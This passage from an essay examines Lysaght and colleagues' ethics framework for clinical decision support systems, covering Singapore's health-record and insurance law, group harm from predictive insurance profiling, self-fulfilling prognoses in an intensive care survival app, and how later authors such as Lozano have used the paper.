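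The authors propose easing the conflict between the doctor's two roles by building the system into ordinary care, so that doctors don't have to enter anything twice. This would reduce the workload but leave a problem of trust. A patient who tells her doctor about heavy drinking wants help with her health, and may not realise that she is also supplying research data. If knowing this would have kept her from mentioning it, the doctor's two roles still conflict, even if the software is convenient.

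Singapore is now relying less on individual consent and more on legal limits on how people use records. Parliament passed the Health Information Act on 12 January 2026, and Singapore Law Watch reports that it should take effect in early 2027. All healthcare providers will have to contribute key patient information to the National Electronic Health Record. Access is generally for patient care, according to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Health Information Bill to Support Coordinated Care Across Singapore's Healthcare Ecosystem*. Batam News Asia (2026) reports that anonymised data can also support research and reviews of cost-effectiveness. The Act fits the Framework's view that consent alone is not enough. The doubts about anonymisation also matter more under the Act, because patients have to rely on anonymisation to protect them.

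### From health record to insurance premium

Group harm is harm to people as members of a group, and it can occur even if nobody's name is disclosed. Lysaght and colleagues illustrate it with diabetes, which can lead to heart disease, kidney disease, eye damage and foot ulcers. In their example, a system analyses the records of many diabetics, including their genetic traits, lifestyles and social circumstances, to identify which kinds of patient tend to follow their treatment plan and avoid complications. A private insurer obtains these profiles and compares new applicants with them. Applicants who resemble the successful patients may get an insurance plan designed for them, while the others pay more or go without cover for some complications.

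Some people gain from this. Certain insurers exclude diabetes complications altogether, so a patient with a favourable profile might get cover that was not available before. The people harmed are those whose profile reflects a lack of money or access to care.

Suppose an insurer covers two groups of 1,000 diabetics and pays $20,000 for each complication. In the poorer group 300 people develop a complication, and in the richer group 150 do. Ignoring overheads and profit, the insurer needs $6,000 from each member of the poorer group and $3,000 from each member of the richer one. A woman in the poorer group who follows her treatment plan carefully still pays twice as much as an equally careful woman in the richer group. If she cannot afford the premium, she may get less care and become more likely to develop complications. The next set of records will then seem to confirm the prediction that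 her group is at higher risk.

Lysaght and colleagues derive several duties from justice. Developers must know of any biases in their training data and be open about them. They must also build in indicators that detect problems as they emerge, and those problems must be reported to the developer for correction. The authors want developers and implementers to share data efficiently so that problems can be reported and corrected.

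These duties suit a system that makes mistakes about a particular group of patients. The antibiotic system in the Singapore interviews, for instance, was trained on data from local patients and gave poor advice for a tourist from India. But a hospital can detect such errors only if it records the relevant traits, such as ethnicity or income, and shares some of that information with the developer. Protecting a group from bias may require its members to give up some privacy.

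The duties are much less useful in the insurance example because the prediction may be accurate. Poorer patients in the example do have more complications, and better training data would only confirm this. The objection is to charging people more for a disadvantage they did not choose, which raises the question of how society should share the costs of illness.

The value of public benefit provides a broader rule. Any risk of harm to individuals or groups must be justified by a significant benefit to the health system, and the greater the risk, the greater the benefit must be. Hospitals need good evidence of the benefits, whereas even potential harms count against a system. If the benefits do not outweigh the burdens, nobody should use the system. The rule is suitably cautious, but it offers no common measure for comparing, for example, a shorter waiting list with a higher insurance premium.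 Taken alone, it would also allow a large benefit for most patients to outweigh serious harm to a few. Preventing that depends on the paper's separate requirement, under justice, that benefits and burdens be distributed fairly.

An insurer's profits would hardly count as a benefit to the health system, so the rule gives a hospital good grounds to refuse to share risk profiles for pricing. But the paper addresses people who build a CDSS or use it for care or research. An insurer that obtains the results does neither, and only the law can reliably restrain it.

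### Singapore's law on insurers since 2019

In 2019, Lysaght and colleagues wrote that the United States had legislation against this type of discrimination and that Singapore did not. They doubted that even such legislation would stop insurers from tailoring plans to CDSS results. Singapore has since added protections, but their description of Singapore is still largely accurate.

The Health Information Act makes it an offence to access the national record for insurance purposes, except for listed medical examinations that other laws require or permit. Insurers can still get information from a patient's doctor. Malay Mail (2026) reports that the doctor needs the patient's explicit consent and may disclose only what is necessary and relevant to a claim or an underwriting assessment, in which the insurer decides whether to offer cover and at what price. An applicant who needs insurance may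 not feel free to refuse consent.

Genetic test results have separate protection. The Singapore Ministry of Health's *Moratorium on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2025) describes an arrangement with the Life Insurance Association, first introduced in 2021, that prohibits the association's members from using these results in underwriting. The ministry's *Protection for Genetic Information and Genetic Test Results* notes an exception for very high-value policies and says legislation will strengthen the protection.

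In *Genetic testing is good for health. But what about insurance?* (The Straits Times, 2026), Menon, Savulescu and Jamuar describe Lina, a teacher whose mother developed breast cancer in her forties. A genetic test would not affect Lina's basic national health insurance, but she is unsure whether it would affect private cover. She also wonders whether an insurer could infer an inherited risk from her family history if she declined the test.

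Lina's worry applies to predictive models in general. Researchers could use anonymised records to find which traits are associated with costly complications, and publish the findings. An insurer could then apply the findings to information that applicants consent to provide, without opening the national record or seeing a genetic test.

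## The intensive care case and how later authors have used the paper

Lysaght and colleagues end their paper with a case from intensive care, where an unfavourable prediction can lead doctors to stop treating someone, whereas in the insurance example it makes cover more expensive. A software developer offers to build an app for the head of intensive care at a large university hospital. The app would predict, in real time, which patients have a significant chance of surviving to discharge and recovering the ability to function. Doctors would get more accurate prognoses, and administrators could plan beds better and spend any savings elsewhere in the hospital. The paper works through the decision under four headings: the problem, the facts, the values and the options.

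### The problem facing the head of the unit

The head of the unit wants fewer patients to go through non-beneficial treatment, meaning treatment very unlikely to help the patient in any meaningful way. Such treatment can cause pain and prolong dying, and it uses up scarce resources. Doctors know that their forecasts are subjective, so an app whose predictions matched theirs could give them more confidence. It could also help families avoid false hopes and make good use of the remaining time. She has to weigh these benefits against the risk that the unit will refuse intensive care to some patients because of a poor prediction. She also has to consider liability and whether the public will suspect the hospital of saving money on people when they are most vulnerable.

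Agreement between the doctor and the app is weaker support than it looks. The app learns from the records of earlier patients, some of whom may have died because doctors stopped treating them. If the app and the doctor agree, the app may be reproducing the same habits that guide the doctor.

Relatives may also feel that doctors have "abandoned the patient to a machine". Lysaght and colleagues therefore want the values and preferences of patients and their families to remain part of the decision, because the app cannot take them into account.

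Another risk is that the app will predict shorter survival for disadvantaged groups. The paper mentions both skewed data and social causes of ill health. As in the insurance example, better data would not remove the social causes. A poor patient gains nothing from a treatment that cannot help her, but if the unit uses the app to ration beds, poorer patients will be denied them more often.

An app could also overestimate a group's survival, which could leave its members without end-of-life care when they need it. In *Understanding Responsible Development in AI-Based Clinical Prediction Models for Mortality*, a plan for a review of such models, Martens, Holodinsky and colleagues (2026) note that unequal prognosis is already a barrier to this care for underrepresented groups.

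### How a prediction can make itself come true

Suppose the app marks 100 patients as dying, but 20 of them would survive if treatment continued. The doctors trust the app and withdraw treatment from all 100, and all of them die. The records now show 100 correct predictions, with no survivors to reveal the 20 errors. If the developer retrains the app on these records, it will predict death for similar patients with even more confidence.

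Lysaght and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They say the app must record the clinician's decision-making, to keep biased data out of retraining. The developer can then exclude patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment. This step is necessary, but it doesn't show how many of those patients would have lived. The remaining records cover only patients whose treatment continued, and they probably differ from the others. Their doctors may have seen signs of recovery, or their families may have insisted. Suppose the doctors had kept treating ten of the 100 patients and two had survived. That result would be a fair measure of the app's errors only if those ten resembled the other 90.

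The paper also mentions freezing the app so that it stops learning. That keeps misleading records out of later versions, but the 20 patients would still die and an audit would still show perfect accuracy. It would be safer to measure the app's accuracy before anyone acts on its predictions. The hospital could run it in the background for a year without showing the predictions to the doctors. The doctors would still withdraw treatment from some patients on their own judgement, so this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

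Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026) treat the danger as a standard design question in *The PALLI-AI Framework*, which proposes a 22-item checklist for AI tools in palliative and end-of-life care. They name the "self-fulfilling prognosis" as one of six ways such tools fail. They think models that predict the withdrawal of life support are especially exposed to it, because a hospital's culture may influence that decision more than the patient's condition does. They tried the checklist on four published studies, and none of those to which this item applied had adequately reported a safeguard. That is a very small sample, and a safeguard may exist without being reported. Mora-Delgado and colleagues present the item as one of their original contributions. Lysaght and colleagues had asked for a safeguard seven years earlier, but not as a reporting requirement.

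### The facts, and patients who outlived their prognosis

Under the second heading, Lysaght and colleagues list the evidence the hospital needs. Research should support the app's accuracy before the hospital introduces it. The hospital should also learn how doctors use the app when talking to patients, how much more efficiently the unit runs without non-beneficial treatment, and what it costs when patients go home too early and return. The case gives no figures for any of this, so any conclusion about the app can only be provisional.

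The paper does cite a study of real patients. In *Resource utilization and outcome in gravely ill intensive care unit patients*, Berge, Maiers and colleagues (2005) searched a database of 38,165 patients admitted to intensive care at one institution between 1994 and 2001. For 248 of them, APACHE III, an established score that estimates the risk of dying in hospital, put that risk at 95% or higher on two consecutive days. If the score had been accurate, at most about 12 of the 248 would have survived, but about 57 (23%) left hospital alive.

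However, all but one of the survivors were moderately or severely disabled, and only 10% of the 248 patients were alive a year later. Lysaght and colleagues cite the study to show that even the best estimates of death have a margin of error. The number of errors also depends on what counts as a benefit. The score was wrong about 57 patients if the aim was survival, but about only one if the aim was survival without moderate or severe disability. The imaginary app predicts both survival and functional recovery, and a doctor who merges the two may end up deciding for a patient that life with a disability is not worth having.

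The study also somewhat supports the paper's insistence on clinical judgement. Doctors had noted in the records of 229 of the patients that death was likely. The other 19 had no such note, and 74% of them survived to discharge, compared with about 19% of the 229. Berge and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians may have recognised patients the score had misjudged. But doctors also have less reason to write such a note about someone who is getting better, and 19 patients is a small group.

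Lysaght and colleagues also conclude from the study that families with unrealistic expectations contribute to excessive treatment. Doctors had noted such expectations in 36 records, and those patients used more resources without living significantly longer. This is a correlation, and it relies on the doctors' own view of what was unrealistic. The study did not test whether an app's prediction would have changed those families' minds.

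### The values and the verdict

Lysaght and colleagues consider professional integrity and public benefit the most relevant values. Integrity requires doctors to treat the patient and family with dignity, consider the family's wishes, and refuse demands for highly invasive treatment that will not help and may prolong dying. Public benefit comes from a more efficient hospital. The app would do much the same job as APACHE but save clinicians time by taking its data directly from the health record.

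Justice comes into the case only "if evidence emerges" of systematic bias, which is too late for a tool whose errors can remove that evidence. If most of the 20 patients in the earlier example had belonged to one ethnic group, the records would still show perfect accuracy for every group.

The paper considers two options, adopting the app or not adopting it, and comes down in favour of adoption on these conditions:

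- The main aim must be to spare patients non-beneficial treatment, with savings as a secondary benefit.
- Doctors must make the decisions and remain accountable for them.
- The clinical team must be able to understand the basis for the app's prediction when it conflicts with their own assessment.
- The hospital must tell patients or their families that it is using the app, and acknowledge that the app is limited in making judgements about values.

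The last condition leaves open what should happen if a family objects to the app.

The condition about aims is meant to protect trust. If a hospital adopted the app mainly to save money, families could reasonably fear that it was judging what the patient was worth. But a wrong prediction does the same harm whatever the hospital intended, and outsiders cannot easily check its motives. It would be more revealing to ask whether the hospital would still want the app if it saved no money, and whether it would pay for more treatment when the app gave a patient better odds than the doctors did.

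Lysaght and colleagues also expect the public to have "even greater confidence" in decisions that advanced technology supports, but they offer no evidence for this. They warn elsewhere that trust could suffer if doctors simply deferred to the app, and a family may find it hard to tell whether a doctor is deferring to the app or only using it for support.

### The case and the Framework's six steps

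The intensive care case departs from the Framework's six steps in several places.

| Step in the Framework | Intensive care case |
|---|---|
| State the problem | Has its own heading, which also contains much of the weighing |
| Identify the values | Has its own heading, after the facts |
| Identify possible actions | Considers only adopting the app or not |
| Weigh the options | Spread across several headings |
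| Choose, and reflect on one's own interests | Reaches a choice but has no separate step for reflection |
| Communicate the decision | Has no separate step |

The added heading on facts is an improvement, because nobody can weigh the benefits of an app without knowing how accurate it is. The narrow choice of options is a loss, because the hospital could also use the app only to plan beds, or let a poor prediction prompt a conversation about palliative care. Mora-Delgado and colleagues describe a trial of the second approach, in which researchers randomised groups of patients rather than individuals. The AI tool raised the rate of palliative care consultations by 44%, and fewer patients returned to hospital within 60 and 90 days. A false alarm here leads to an unnecessary consultation, which is much less serious than a mistaken withdrawal of treatment.

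The lack of a step for reflection matters because the verdict depends heavily on the hospital's aims. The head of the unit has limited resources and would benefit from having more beds free, so she has an interest in believing that the app serves patients. Under the Framework, she would need to examine that interest and explain the decision to everyone with a stake in it. In the case, her task is to consider how to manage "patient and public perceptions", which is narrower and could even work against openness.

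### A tool that predicts what doctors would do

*Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same bedside decision but does not cite the 2019 paper. It describes a tool that predicts doctors' choices instead of patients' survival. Thirty-six intensive care doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals each judged 25 invented cases, choosing whether to continue life support, continue it for a trial week, or withdraw it. The researchers then estimated how much weight the doctors gave to each of twelve factors. When a doctor enters a patient's details, the tool shows what share of colleagues would make each choice and uses colours to show which factors count for and against continuing. In one example, 9% would have continued treatment.

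This design meets two of the demands Lysaght and colleagues made. Doctors can see the basis for the result, and the patient's values count, because the doctor enters whether the patient would probably accept future disability. The trial week also gives a patient some time to prove a pessimistic forecast wrong.

The tool does not learn from deaths, so withdrawing treatment cannot make it look more accurate. But Thoral and colleagues recognise that it may reinforce majority opinion. If developers later updated it with the choices of doctors who had already seen its output, the majority view could become self-reinforcing, much like the app's predictions.

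The weights also raise a question of justice. In the model, being 85 instead of 40 counted more against continuing treatment (about 5.6 points) than the patient's probable refusal of future disability (about 3.3 points). A doctor can see this and disagree with it, but she can't use the tool to determine whether her colleagues are right to give age so much weight.

### Later use of the paper

Ngiam's undated slide presentation, *Impact of AI on Population Health and its Ethical Considerations*, lists the paper's five values as the key principles for AI decision-making. He repeats the paper's main issues and its view that responsibility lies with the clinician, and he calls for AI tools to be tested in clinical trials like any other medical intervention. The slides omit the intensive care case and the method for balancing values. They show the paper's values reaching a wider audience, but Ngiam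 co-wrote the paper, so they are weak evidence of its influence on others.

Some later works cite the paper only to refer readers to it. Xafis and colleagues, whose work is part of the same project, do this when they discuss companies that might use shared data to pressure people into buying health products.

Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, uses the paper much more fully. He cites it partly for background, such as a list of what a CDSS can do, but he also devotes a section to what he calls the "Lysaght Integration Proposal", one of two proposals he examines for building ethics into these systems. He goes through the five values and the four headings, and restates the intensive care verdict without disputing it, including the condition that saving money must not be the main aim.

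Lozano's summary also changes the original. He begins the first step with four aims of the medical profession: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, benefiting patients and reducing excessive costs. He links these to the four familiar principles of bioethics, which he then wants decision-makers to balance. Lysaght and colleagues do not use those principles as a set. Adding autonomy fills a gap in their five values, but a reader who knew the paper only through Lozano would not realise that the original list omits it.

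Lozano also places cost reduction under justice, whereas the original treats efficiency as a public benefit. He says that a hospital administrator may put justice ahead of a patient's autonomy, so under his version an administrator could put a budget cut ahead of autonomy by presenting it as a demand of justice.

Lozano calls the proposal "very interesting" but makes two criticisms. One is that its four steps ignore intuition and assume people make moral decisions by reasoning. He relies on psychological research suggesting that people often react to a moral problem first and find reasons afterwards. For example, a doctor who has just watched a patient die slowly on a ventilator may favour the app at once, then use the four steps to justify her decision.

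This is a fair warning about how people might misuse the steps, but it doesn't show that the steps are wrong. A procedure can set out how people should decide even if they usually decide differently, and Lozano himself says that the psychological models only describe how people reason. The Framework also partly allows for the problem, since it calls for personal wisdom and reflection on one's own interests. The criticism is stronger against the intensive care case, which has no step for that reflection.

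Lozano also criticises the process for lacking a solid normative foundation, meaning a theory of why its results should bind anyone. He proposes discourse ethics, which he takes from the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel, Jürgen Habermas and Adela Cortina. On this view, a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where all have the same chance to speak and to question any claim, and nobody uses pressure to silence others.

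Xafis and colleagues deliberately gave the Framework no single foundation, so that people with different moral theories could work together. Lozano neither cites the Framework, where they explain this, nor answers their argument. They could reply that discourse ethics is also a contested theory, and that a utilitarian on the hospital's committee would have no reason to accept it. The theory is also hard to apply in intensive care, where many of the people most affected are too ill to join a discussion. Lozano acknowledges that illness and stress can limit what patients and their families are able to decide, but does not rework the intensive care case to show how his approach would deal with this.

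Lozano is more persuasive when he argues that the people an AI system affects should have a say while developers are still planning it. In the intensive care case, the developer approaches the head of the unit, and she weighs the interests of patients and families on their behalf. The Framework includes engagement among its sixteen values, but Lysaght and colleagues did not choose it as one of their five. A hospital could give patients and families a say without adopting discourse ethics. For example, before the developer decides what the app should predict, the hospital could ask former intensive care patients and bereaved relatives what they would count as a meaningful recovery.
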